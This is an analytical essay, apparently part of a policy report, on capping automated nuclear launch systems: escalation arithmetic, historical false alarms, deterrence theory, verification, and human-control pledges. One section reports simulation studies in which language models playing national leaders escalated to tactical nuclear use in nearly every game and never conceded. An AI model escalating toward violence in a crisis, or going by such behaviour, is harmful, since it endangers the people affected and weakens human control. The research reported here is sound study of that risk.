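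A designer could reduce the damage much further by aiming the few weapons at remote places. At the silo average of 2,200 deaths per warhead, 12 warheads would kill about 26,000 people. But an enemy would also know where they were aimed.

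## Whether the other side would keep its reply small

A launch limit restricts only the attacker's weapons. The attacked country's leaders could answer 12 warheads with a thousand. The fourth premise is that they would answer with few or none.

### Three kinds of exchange

Suppose country A's automated system has a launch limit of 12 warheads, one on each missile, and fires them all at country B by mistake. If B fires *r* weapons for each one it receives, the total is 12 × (1 + *r*). That makes 24 weapons if B answers one for one and 36 if it answers two for one. The total stays small if *r* is small, but only A has accepted a limit. B's leaders choose *r*, and with 1,200 warheads ready to fire they could make it 100. A's leaders are still alive, because nobody had attacked them before the launch, and they might answer B's reply with all the weapons the automated system could not launch,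 so the only firm limit on the damage is the combined size of the two arsenals.

Even a small chance of a large reply can matter more than the size of A's limit. If there is a one in 50 chance that B fires 1,000 warheads, and otherwise it fires nothing, the average reply is 20 warheads, more than the 12 that A's limit allows. Halving the limit would cut A's attack by six warheads, while halving the chance of the large reply would cut the average reply by ten. A smaller attack would probably also make the large reply less likely, but nobody knows by how much.

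If both countries are limited, the result depends on what the limits cover. They might limit their automated systems but keep large forces under human command. The automated systems could then fire no more than 24 warheads between them, and people on both sides would decide whether to fire the rest after seeing cities destroyed. Alternatively, each country might own only 12 ready warheads, so the two together could fire no more than 24 that day. This would cap the damage, but it requires a disarmament agreement, which A cannot bring about by limiting itself.

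Suppose countries A and B have both automated their forces to launch one weapon in reply to each incoming one. A's sensors report a missile that does not exist, and A's system fires one in reply. B's sensors correctly detect that missile, and B's system fires one back. A's system then responds to this real missile, and the exchange continues until one side reaches its launch limit or a person shuts a system down. If each side is limited to 12 launches, the exchange ends after 24. A limit on one side would be enough to end it, because the other side's system fires only in reply to an incoming weapon.

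If each side takes two minutes to reply and each missile flies for half an hour, the two sides would launch 15 missiles before the first one landed. If people stopped the exchange after ten minutes, five missiles would already be in flight, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

The exchange would grow much faster if each system fired two weapons for each one it detected. A would answer the false report with two missiles, B would answer those with four, and so on. Without limits, ten volleys would bring the total to 2,046 missiles after 20 minutes, before any had landed. With a limit of 12 missiles each, both systems would run out after five volleys. A launch limit helps most in this case, because people would have almost no time to understand what was happening. Requiring an explosion before any reply would help even more, because the false report would not be followed by an explosion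 and A would never fire.

### Szilard's one for one

A better rule might let an exchange end sooner. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed one in his story *The Voice of the Dolphins*. America prepares to invade Iraq, and Russia names twelve American cities. Russia says that if American troops cross the border, it will pick one of the twelve, give people four weeks to leave, and demolish the city with a single rocket. America threatens to destroy two Russian cities in return. Russia points out that if both sides destroyed two cities for each one they lost, the loss of one city would lead step by step to the loss of them all. It offers "one for one" instead. It would tolerate the destruction of one Russian city with as many inhabitants as the American one, and would destroy exactly one more American city for each further city it lost.

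Under this rule, the exchange ends after the second shot because Russia, unlike the machines in the earlier example, does not respond to America's retaliation. An engineer could program the rule by having each system count the weapons it has received and sent, and fire only when it has received more than it has sent. If B deliberately fires one missile, A fires one back. Each system has then sent as many as it has received, so neither fires again.

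A false detection breaks the rule, because the two systems then keep different accounts.

| Event | A's count (received / sent) | B's count (received / sent) |
|---|---|---|
| A's sensors report a missile that does not exist | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| A fires one | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| B fires one | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| A fires one | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| B fires one | 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 |

Each shot evens the score by one country's count and makes it uneven by the other's, so the exchange never ends. B could stop it after A's first missile by tolerating a difference of one. But if A learned of this tolerance, A could destroy one city without a reply.

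Szilard's plan also relied on conditions that would be missing in an accident. In the story, the two governments exchange notes before anything happens, the city is empty, and everyone knows who fired and why. A poll of the thirty largest American cities finds that 85 per cent of those with an opinion would destroy only one Russian city in return. Some officials doubt that people would still feel this way after losing a city, but nobody finds out because America withdraws.

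### Bargaining with limited violence

The economist Thomas Schelling developed the best-known theory of restraint in war. He saw limited war as a kind of bargaining, in which each side shows how far it means to go by what it attacks and what it leaves alone. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* quotes passages, apparently his, that describe a reprisal as something a country had held back and could have gone on holding back if its enemy had kept to their bargain. The example is the Korean War, in which both sides kept to limits that they could see but had not signed. The United States did not bomb China or use nuclear weapons, and the other side left American ships at sea and bases in Japan almost entirely alone.

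B can recognize a launch limit as restraint only if it can tell that A is holding back. B sees 12 missiles, but not the software that held back the rest, so it could take the small number as an offer to stop or as all that A had managed to fire so far.

The risk of an accidental attack has been another reason for wanting limited nuclear options. Drell and von Hippel (1976) recall that in 1970 President Nixon stressed the need for something other than massive retaliation to answer a small and "possibly accidental" attack. A president whose only plan is to fire everything must either do nothing or turn an accident into a catastrophe. *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options* applies similar reasoning to China, whose nuclear build-up would leave America with threats too suicidal to be believable. Costlow (2023) argues that if leaders are convinced no nuclear war can stay limited, their belief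 could be self-fulfilling, because nobody will have planned in calmer times how to stop one.

This is a good argument for planning, but it does not show that the plans would work. Arms Control Wonk (2010) observes that deterrence is most convincing as a concept and that plans for limited nuclear war are the hardest operational plans to believe in.

### Powell's model

The political scientist Robert Powell put the theory into mathematical form in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation* (1989). Earlier models had concentrated on brinkmanship, in which states apply pressure by raising the risk of an unlimited war. Powell instead modelled states that inflict limited damage to make the threat of further damage more believable. He treated this as sequential bargaining with incomplete information, meaning that the players move in turn and a player does not know everything that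 matters about the other, such as how much damage it would accept before giving way.

The results suggest that states prefer smaller, less destructive options. A simplified calculation, which is not Powell's own, shows why. Suppose a state is fighting over something worth *V*. A limited strike makes the enemy give way with probability *q*, and brings a reply that costs *c*. The strike is worth making only if

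*qV* > *c*.

If *V* is 100 and *q* is one in five, a strike is worth making if the reply would inflict a loss of 5, but not if it would inflict a loss of 50. An enemy who can make the same calculation will believe the threat of a small strike and dismiss the threat of a large one. This supports the fourth premise, because the state that receives a small strike faces a similar calculation when it chooses its reply.

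The bargaining works only if each player can see the other's last move, choose whether to continue, and stop when continuing would do it too much harm. An automatic system that fires in response to a false alarm meets none of these conditions. There is no dispute over *V*, so B cannot end the exchange by conceding. A's system applies its rule however much harm B's reply might do. The model could still describe what B's leaders do next, but they would be looking for a purpose that the strike did not have.

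Powell also found that options for attacking military forces are worth having. Such attacks may be reasonable for a state that is bargaining, but they could make B's reply to an accident larger, because B would have reason to aim at A's remaining missiles, which takes many warheads. Powell argues in his later book that limited retaliation and brinkmanship are fundamentally similar. If so, we should expect a limited exchange to carry some risk of an unlimited one.

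### When the means of control break down

The Australian strategist Desmond Ball made the classic case against controlled nuclear war in 1981. Leaders can keep a war limited only if they know what has been hit and can communicate with their forces and the enemy, which requires equipment that nuclear explosions damage. The Christian Science Monitor's *Strategist calls limited nuclear war 'nonsense'* reported that even airborne command posts, which planners considered the only ones likely to survive, could operate for only about three days. By then the crews would be exhausted, the engines would be short of oil, and the landing fields would probably be gone.

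In 1980, the year before it published Ball's paper, the International Institute for Strategic Studies judged that leaders were unlikely to have enough information for full control once an exchange had passed 50 to 100 detonations, according to the newspaper report *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*. This estimate supports a launch limit, because if A and B each fire 12 warheads, the total of 24 is less than half the lower figure.

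The number of warheads matters less if they are aimed at the command system. The American studies of decapitation found that a few warheads aimed there could damage control more than a hundred aimed at remote silos. So after a limited automatic strike, B can control its reply only if the strike avoided B's leaders and their communications. A strike on B's cities would probably hit both, because governments are based in capitals.

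Broken command links could leave a country unable to reply at all, a possibility that Carter (1985) mentions for the United States. But the fear of such decapitation can make a large reply more likely. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* warns that states with vulnerable command systems may try to protect their arsenals in ways that could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear war, especially in a crisis. If B has delegated its launch authority or built an automatic system of its own, a small strike on its capital could set off the largest reply.

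Ball concluded that the lack of control would deter leaders from ordering even a limited strike. He may have been right, but deterring leaders would not prevent a launch that no leader ordered.

### A small launch or the start of a large one

B must also work out what a small launch means before it can decide how to answer. Three missiles might be an accident, a deliberate limited strike, or the start of an all-out attack that targets B's leaders first. B has only minutes to work out which.

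Whether a small launch is more likely to be an accident or the start of an all-out attack depends heavily on the political situation. Suppose that in a quiet month the chance of an accidental small launch is one in 10,000, the chance of an all-out attack is also one in 10,000, and one all-out attack in ten begins with a small strike. Leaving aside deliberate limited strikes, a small launch is then ten times more likely to be an accident than the start of an all-out attack. If a crisis raises the chance of an all-out attack to one in 100, the same launch is ten times more likely to be the start of one than an accident. The chance of an accident would also rise in a crisis, because a government would switch on its automatic system then. But even if that chance rose fivefold, the launch would still be twice as likely to be the start of an attack.

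A publicly known limit might help B guess that a launch came from A's automated system. If B's inspectors had confirmed that the system controlled exactly 12 missiles, a launch of those 12 and no others would suggest that the system had fired them. A's leaders could telephone B to say so. However, if A were planning a larger attack, it could fire the same 12 missiles first and make the same call so that B would hesitate.

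### What the false alarms would have triggered

The early-warning systems of both superpowers produced false alarms of very different sizes during the Cold War. On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). The radar was picking up its own signal reflected from the rising moon, which its designers had not considered. Accounts differ on whether the officers on duty were calm or close to panic. Scientists fixed the problem within weeks.

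Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite watching the American missile fields falsely reported one launch, then two, and eventually five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The Soviets had chosen its low viewing angle to reduce background light, but near the autumn equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up to produce such a reflection.

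Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that had to validate the warning. He took no action because he understood that the United States would begin a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) notes that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. It is not clear who could have ordered a launch that night, so Petrov's decision may not have been the last barrier to one.

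The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) describes two American false alarms in which the reported number of missiles rose quickly. In November 1979, officers first told the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that 250 missiles were on their way, and then 2,200. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced zeros with 2s in routine messages, which then showed two missiles and later 200.

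We can compare these alarms using the example of a president's pre-selected responses. The system fires one weapon in response to a single missile, four in response to two to ten, and six in response to any larger attack. The last column assumes that the system has no lock and treats every new total as a new attack.

| False alarm | Missiles reported | Reply to the final report, then lock | Reply to every report, no lock |
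|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | A massive attack | 6 | 6 |
| November 1979 | 250, then 2,200 | 6 | 12 |
| June 1980 | 2, then 200 | 6 | 10 |
| September 1983 | 1, rising one at a time to 5 | 4 | 17 |

The smallest of the four alarms produces the most launches in the last column because its count changed most often. With a lock, the 1983 system would have made the mistake Petrov avoided and fired four missiles, or only one if it had responded to the first report.

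Petrov took the small number of missiles as evidence that the warning was false, but a system built to answer small attacks with small replies would have fired a few missiles in response. His reasoning would also be less reliable if both sides had limited automatic forces, because an attack by five missiles would no longer be absurd.

However, his rule would not have helped in 1960 or 1979, when the warnings showed the massive attack that everyone expected. A launch limit makes a false alarm of that size less dangerous, but it may make a small one more dangerous by giving a government a reply that seems modest enough to automate.

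Nobody can say how the United States would have answered four real Soviet missiles in the autumn of 1983. Relations were very tense, and NATO was preparing an exercise that Soviet leaders feared was a cover for an invasion. Warning systems can also react to each other before anything is launched. During the 1979 alarm, ten American fighters and the president's airborne command post took off. When journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see such an alert and start a "chain reaction", an American defence official would not rule it out. He said he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

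### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can study whether a nuclear war would stay limited by having language models simulate one. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with a total of 329 turns, in seven kinds of crisis. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither player saw the other's choice until both had moved.

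At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, apparently in only two games, since two of the cases involved the same pair in the same scenario. So nuclear use stopped short of all-out war in about 18 of those 20 games.

This result supports the fourth premise less than it seems to, because the actions "short of all-out war" included an "expanded nuclear campaign". Players threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76 per cent of the games. Most games also ended in a knockout, so some may have stopped because one side had won rather than because anyone showed restraint. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves, including threats and signals, and after 18 per cent of moves that involved tactical use or anything above it. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

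The games also included accidents, in which the program, with a small probability, replaced a player's chosen action with a more violent one. Only that player knew the change was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games and led to two of the three all-out wars. In one of those wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into a full strategic attack. A failed launch limit would have much the same effect, and the opponent would have no way to know that its enemy had meant to do less.

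Behaviour depended on the model and the setting. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English, and asks whether other languages might bring out more restraint. With *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), researchers have since begun to test models on arms control and proliferation as well as escalation.

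These games are a poor guide to how an automatic launcher would behave, because a rule-based launcher does not bluff or weigh its reputation. As Payne says, nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and his scenarios are deliberately artificial, with fictional states and a winner at the end. The games are more useful as a model of the leaders who would have to respond to a launch without knowing whether anyone had intended it. But language models are doubtful stand-ins for those leaders too. In an earlier study that Payne cites, they were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

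Real leaders have a better record, since no crisis between great powers has led to nuclear use. Payne cautions that this record covers only eighty years and may partly reflect luck. It also includes no case in which a leader had to choose a reply after a nuclear weapon had landed, as B would have to after a mistaken launch.

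## Whether a limited automatic force would still deter

A low launch limit makes both an accidental launch and a real retaliation less destructive. The fifth premise is that the smaller threat would still deter an attack.

### How many cities are enough

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought the threat of losing one city was enough to deter. In 1969 he wrote that real political leaders would recognise in advance that bringing one hydrogen bomb onto one of their own cities was a catastrophic blunder, and that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons* reported that he still thought so in 1978, when he called analysts who set acceptable levels of loss "inhuman".

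McGeorge Bundy made the central claim of minimum deterrence, that the ability to destroy a few cities is enough to deter a nuclear attack. If he was right, a government would lose very little deterrence by limiting its automated system to ten weapons, because an eleventh would add very little.

The American government did not plan on this basis. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) reports that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary and Bundy's colleague, rejected a minimum deterrent based on submarines in a memo to Kennedy. He wanted "assured destruction", which he defined in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech as the ability to do unacceptable damage to any aggressor or combination of aggressors, even after a surprise first strike. By the late 1960s, his department took "unacceptable" to mean killing a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population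 and destroying half of Soviet industry, which would take hundreds of weapons. A speaker in an interview held by WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, recalls that McNamara's estimate had "an ample margin of safety". McNamara then also required some ability to limit damage to the United States, which meant having weapons to use against Soviet forces.

Critics of minimum deterrence argue that leaders might not retaliate if an enemy destroyed most of their missiles but spared their cities. If they fired their last ten weapons at the enemy's cities, they would probably lose their own. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the research organisation RAND, thought that a president whose anger had time to cool might see little sense in revenge. An enemy who expected this might risk the attack. Automation answers this objection, the best-known one to minimum deterrence, because a machine would retaliate anyway.

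Automation does not resolve the other objections. Some leaders may care less about a city than Bundy did. Kahn pointed out that the Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt within six years. A few weapons aimed at cities are also poorly suited to lesser threats, such as an invasion of an ally. In War on the Rocks, Lowther and McGiffin complain that Russia and China can move up and down the "escalation ladder", the range of steps between a crisis and all-out war, in ways the United States cannot. A machine that fires ten weapons after a nuclear attack would add only one step.

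Kahn also thought certain punishment was the wrong goal. He wrote that a small but certain punishment might deter a criminal, but that nations "may be better deterred by a small risk of utter destruction" (quoted in John Wohlstetter's compendium *Herman Kahn*, 2010).

A comparison shows where he and Bundy disagree. Suppose an automatic force is certain to destroy three cities, while a large force under human command could destroy 200 but has only a 5 per cent chance of receiving the order. The large force destroys ten cities on average, so an enemy who weighs average losses fears it more, unless the chance of an order falls below 1.5 per cent. An enemy who thinks as Bundy did will care more about the chance of losing any city at all, which is 100 per cent with the automatic force and 5 per cent with the large one.

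China's history offers some support for Bundy's view. For decades China had at most a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States, and no country attacked it with nuclear weapons, though perhaps none wanted to. China has since moved away from a small arsenal. It has roughly 600 warheads and is on course for about 1,500 by 2035, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026).

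A government could also put ten weapons under automatic control and keep the rest under human command. An enemy planning to kill the country's leaders would then face a nearly certain small retaliation and some chance of a very large one. This makes the fifth premise much easier to defend, because the automatic weapons have to deter only an enemy who hopes that nobody will be left to give orders. But the hundreds of other weapons would still exist, with all the dangers of a large reply.

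### Kahn's six criteria

In 1960, Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. He explored these qualities with an imaginary "Doomsday Machine", described in an excerpt reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). A computer monitors sensors all over the United States and is connected to a device, perhaps buried thousands of feet underground, that can destroy all human life. The computer triggers the device if, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country.

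| Kahn's criterion | Doomsday Machine | Automatic force limited to ten weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening | Kills everyone | Destroys up to ten cities, probably fewer after an attack |
| Inexorable | Nothing can stop it | An enemy can destroy or intercept the weapons |
| Persuasive | An enemy may doubt that anyone would build it | An enemy can more easily believe that it exists |
| Cheap | Kahn supposes $10 billion | Needs few weapons, but must protect them well |
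| Not prone to accidents | A coding error kills everyone | Errors are just as likely but kill far fewer people |
| Controllable | Nobody can intervene | Nobody can intervene before it has fired ten weapons |

Kahn thought that, coding errors aside, the doomsday machine would seem to be the ideal deterrent against a direct attack. He still called it totally unsatisfactory, because a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". A launch limit greatly reduces the number of deaths but leaves the killing just as automatic.

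Kahn also argued that the Doomsday Machine would be unacceptable even if people controlled it reliably, since no country would pay to give a few individuals that kind of power over the whole world. This objection does not apply to a ten-weapon system, because several national leaders already control far more weapons. But if a release limit on a large arsenal failed, the result would be close to another of Kahn's imaginary devices, the "Homicide Pact Machine", which automatically destroys both countries if deterrence fails. Kahn thought it had many of the same drawbacks as the Doomsday Machine.

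He also reported asking people to choose between an invulnerable system with a 1 per cent risk of accidental war and a system that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most chose the second. A small automatic force could have both weaknesses, because a false alarm could set it off and a clever enemy could destroy it before it launched.

### How many of ten weapons would arrive

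*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) disputes a journalist's claim from the same year that even an enemy with ten thousand missiles would be foolish to attack a country that had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that this assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even if each bomber stood in a very strong shelter at a separate base, he put its chance of surviving an attack by that enemy at about one in a million. He thought a modest civil defence programme might keep the damage tolerable even if all ten bombs arrived.

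Wohlstetter listed six requirements for a force that must strike second. It must be safe and affordable to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets. Automation helps with the decision but does not protect the weapons.

Suppose that half of a country's weapons survive an attack, 80 per cent of the survivors work, and 70 per cent of those get through the enemy's defences. Each missile carries one warhead. Under a stock limit of ten, the average number that arrive is

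10 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 2.8.

A release limit of ten over a large stock does better. If the country has 400 missiles, 200 survive, and the system can still choose ten to fire. The average is then

10 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6.

A stock limit allows more damage after a false alarm, when all the weapons are intact, than in a real retaliation. The table uses the same assumed reliability and defences in every case.

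| Arrangement | Arrive after a real attack | Arrive after a false alarm | Arrive after a false alarm if the software limit also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock limit of 10 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Stock limit of 20 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Stock limit of 36 | 10.1 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Release limit of 10 over 400 missiles | 5.6 | 5.6 | 224 |

The stock limit is harder to break, but it makes the force easier for an enemy to destroy, because there are only ten weapons. The owner could make up for this by raising the stock from 10 to 20, which would double both the retaliation and the damage from an error. With 100-kiloton warheads on cities like the imaginary one used earlier, a false alarm would kill an average of 1.2 million people, up from about 620,000. If only one weapon in ten could survive an attack, a mistaken launch would do ten times as much damage as a real retaliation.

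The averages also don't show the chance that no weapon arrives. If each of the ten weapons survives or is destroyed independently of the others, that chance is about 4 per cent under the stock limit and well below 1 per cent under the release limit. If all ten are on one submarine that the enemy has an even chance of finding, the average is still 2.8, but the chance of no retaliation is about 50 per cent. An enemy that knows it has found the submarine runs little risk of retaliation.

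The survival rate of one half is also generous, because an enemy can choose how many warheads to send at each weapon. If it sends three, and each has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target, only 2.7 per cent of the weapons survive. Attacking a stock of ten this way takes 30 warheads, and an average of 0.15 weapons arrive in return. Attacking 400 silos takes 1,200 warheads and leaves an average of about 11 missiles, just enough to fill a release limit of ten.

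An enemy that knows the limit can also work out how many interceptors to buy. Suppose it has 20, and each stops a missile half the time. If the country has a stock of ten missiles and loses half, it can send four working missiles. The enemy can fire five interceptors at each, leaving each missile about a one-in-30 chance of getting through. Under the release limit, the country sends eight working missiles and an average of 1.5 get through. If it could fire all 200 of its surviving missiles, 160 would work and the same interceptors would stop about ten of them.

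These weaknesses strengthen the case for putting the weapons on submarines, preferably several. If nearly all the weapons survive, a stock limit of ten delivers almost 5.6 weapons, about as many as the release limit does. Better protection also weakens the case for automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that stronger second-strike forces would reduce the temptation to automate, at least for states that want automation for defence. Submarines would not solve the problem of leaders being killed, but a government that knows its weapons will survive has less reason to insist on a response within minutes.

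### Automated threats in survey experiments

No government has openly used an automatic launch system to threaten another in a crisis, so political scientists have tested the idea on people who might have to respond. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments in Britain, which they reported in *Out of the Loop* (2025) and a revised version, *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, the usual human launch procedure applied, while in the other, Russia's AI would launch a weapon automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American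 intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier? | Did it make people more willing to back down? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | In that direction, but not statistically significant |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No, about 39 per cent either way | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

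In the first experiment, participants read a sentence saying that a computer or Putin would make the final decision. The second experiment left that sentence out, because a real system might have an override, and so was a harder test. The MPs also read the milder wording. Because there were few MPs, each read both threats in random order, while each member of the public read only one. This gets more information from a small sample, but it also encourages people to compare the two threats, which real leaders could not do.

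In the first experiment, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line when the threat was automatic, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest".

Automation made the MPs more willing to back down, even though it didn't make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate of that likelihood when facing a machine that nobody can bargain with. MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented threat would be easier to cite when explaining a retreat to voters, in which case automation mainly gave them an excuse to back down rather than frightening them.

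The public also thought an accidental launch was more likely with automation, by over 13 percentage points in the first experiment, whereas the MPs' estimates did not differ significantly. This fear can make an opponent more cautious, but it conflicts with the owner's aim of reassuring the world that the system is safe.

The 2025 version says that automation helps "in a limited set of circumstances". Those circumstances differ from the ones a limited retaliatory force would face. In the experiments, an aggressor uses nuclear threats to keep others out of a conventional war, and people have good reason to suspect a bluff. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is more believable to begin with, so automation may add less credibility. Participants also did not have to wonder whether the system existed, because intelligence agencies in the scenario had confirmed it.

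The experiments also never varied the size of the threat, which was "at least one" weapon in both versions. The results are mild evidence that an automatic threat can work without a promise of total destruction, although participants may have imagined that many more weapons would follow. Repeating the same scenario with one, ten or a thousand weapons would test this directly.

### Whether a smaller threat is easier to believe

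When a person has to carry out a nuclear threat, a threat to launch a few weapons is often more believable than a threat to launch many, because the enemy's retaliation is likely to be less destructive. Bargaining by limited strikes relied on this reasoning. It does not apply directly to a machine, which will launch either ten weapons or a thousand, as programmed, once the conditions are met.

The size of the automatic force still affects whether an enemy believes that anyone switched it on. Kahn expected most decision-makers to prefer a large risk of surprise attack to buying a Doomsday Machine. An enemy might expect the same reluctance and so dismiss a claim that a thousand weapons were under automatic control, but find a claim of ten plausible.

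Suppose the enemy thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a ten-weapon system is really switched on, but only a 10 per cent chance that a thousand-weapon system is. At the delivery rates above, it would expect an average of 2.2 weapons to get through from the small system and 28 from the large one, even though it finds the small one eight times as believable. Whether the small system deters better depends again on whether the enemy thinks like Bundy or like Kahn.

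A small automatic threat is probably more believable than a large one, but not necessarily more effective. It should work best against an enemy who hopes to escape all retaliation by killing the leadership, since even one or two weapons would spoil that hope, and worst against one who already expects to lose several cities and is willing to accept that.

### Checking the limit

To be deterred, an enemy has to believe that the system is on and will launch its weapons, but it doesn't have to believe that the launch will be limited. Some doubt about the limit might even strengthen deterrence, and Kahn warned against making enemies "feel too safe". But after an accidental launch, the country under attack is more likely to keep its reply small if it trusts that no more weapons are coming, so the same doubt could lead to a larger reply.

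An outsider could hardly verify a software limit. Lin expects international agreements restricting AI in nuclear systems to fail because compliance would be very hard to verify, even with highly intrusive inspections. Schwartz and Horowitz think states would be very unlikely to share the source code, for fear that an enemy would find a weakness. Even if inspectors read all the code, they could not know that the same program would be running the next day. Changing the limit from ten weapons to 400 might mean editing one number. A limit based on launch codes has a similar problem, because inspectors can confirm that a code is in a distant safe but cannot prove that the launch computer has no copy.

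Inspectors can count missiles much more easily. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit the other country's bases at short notice and check how many warheads a chosen missile carried. Those visits stopped in 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty expired, but they showed that rivals can count the warheads on each other's missiles without learning how the warheads work.

Hidden weapons are harder to rule out. Kahn thought it would be "child's play" for a nuclear power to hide hundreds of bombs, but he was arguing against total disarmament. A stock limit is less strict, because a warhead in a secret store breaks it only once someone fits it to a missile on a launcher. Missiles and launchers are much bigger than warheads, and silos and submarines are very hard to hide from satellites during construction. A country with tunnels and truck-mounted launchers could conceal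 more.

Inspection makes land-based missiles easier to target, because anyone who can confirm that there are exactly ten also knows where to aim. Putting the missiles on submarines would partly solve this. Inspectors could count the loaded tubes in port, seal the empty ones and watch the submarine leave, after which nobody outside its own navy would know where it was. But they would have to do the same for every missile submarine in the fleet, and they could check the seals for cheating only when a submarine came home.

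### Keeping to the limit in a crisis

A government might choose ten weapons in a quiet year, when it expects half of them to survive an attack and an average of 2.8 to be delivered. If a crisis convinces it that only one in ten would survive, that average falls to 0.56. The government would need 50 weapons to bring it back to 2.8, and a false alarm would then deliver 28, because no attack would have destroyed any of them. Commanders would also be more likely to believe a false warning during the crisis.

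A leader would raise a release limit before a stock limit, because it could be done in minutes without anyone outside knowing. Raising a stock limit takes crews, trucks and usually days, and satellites might detect the work. This makes cheating harder, but an enemy who sees the loading might attack before it is finished, so raising the limit could bring on the attack the owner feared.

A treaty would add some political pressure to comply, but Kahn did not expect shame to stop a determined government. He thought a violator might plead historical necessity or claim that the other side had cheated first. He also wanted every nuclear power to fear accidental war enough to accept "substantial degradations of capability". A launch limit requires this kind of sacrifice, and governments would have to keep making it when they most wanted the capability back.

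Raising the limit secretly makes little sense, because it would increase the damage from an accident without deterring an enemy that doesn't know about the extra weapons. A leader could instead announce a limit of 50 and keep the real one at 10, which would add to the threat without increasing the number of weapons an error could launch. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that states may have an incentive to bluff about automation. But if the system fired its 10 weapons by mistake, the country they hit would expect 40 more.

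## Requiring human approval instead of a numerical limit

Most governments that have taken a position want a person to decide on every launch, which is a simpler rule than a launch limit. In effect, this sets the limit on automatic launches at zero, so nobody has to find a number that is both low enough to be tolerable and high enough to deter. But the rule works only if somebody is alive, in contact and willing to doubt a warning of attack.

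### What governments have promised

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control over actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". They made the pledge in a paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review used similar words later that year. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states have yet to explain fully which actions count as critical. Software that selects which flashes on a satellite image an officer sees is already helping to inform the decision whether to use nuclear weapons.

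In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only that decision, not the warning before it or the launch after it. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that the statement was a valuable first step.

In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further and barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

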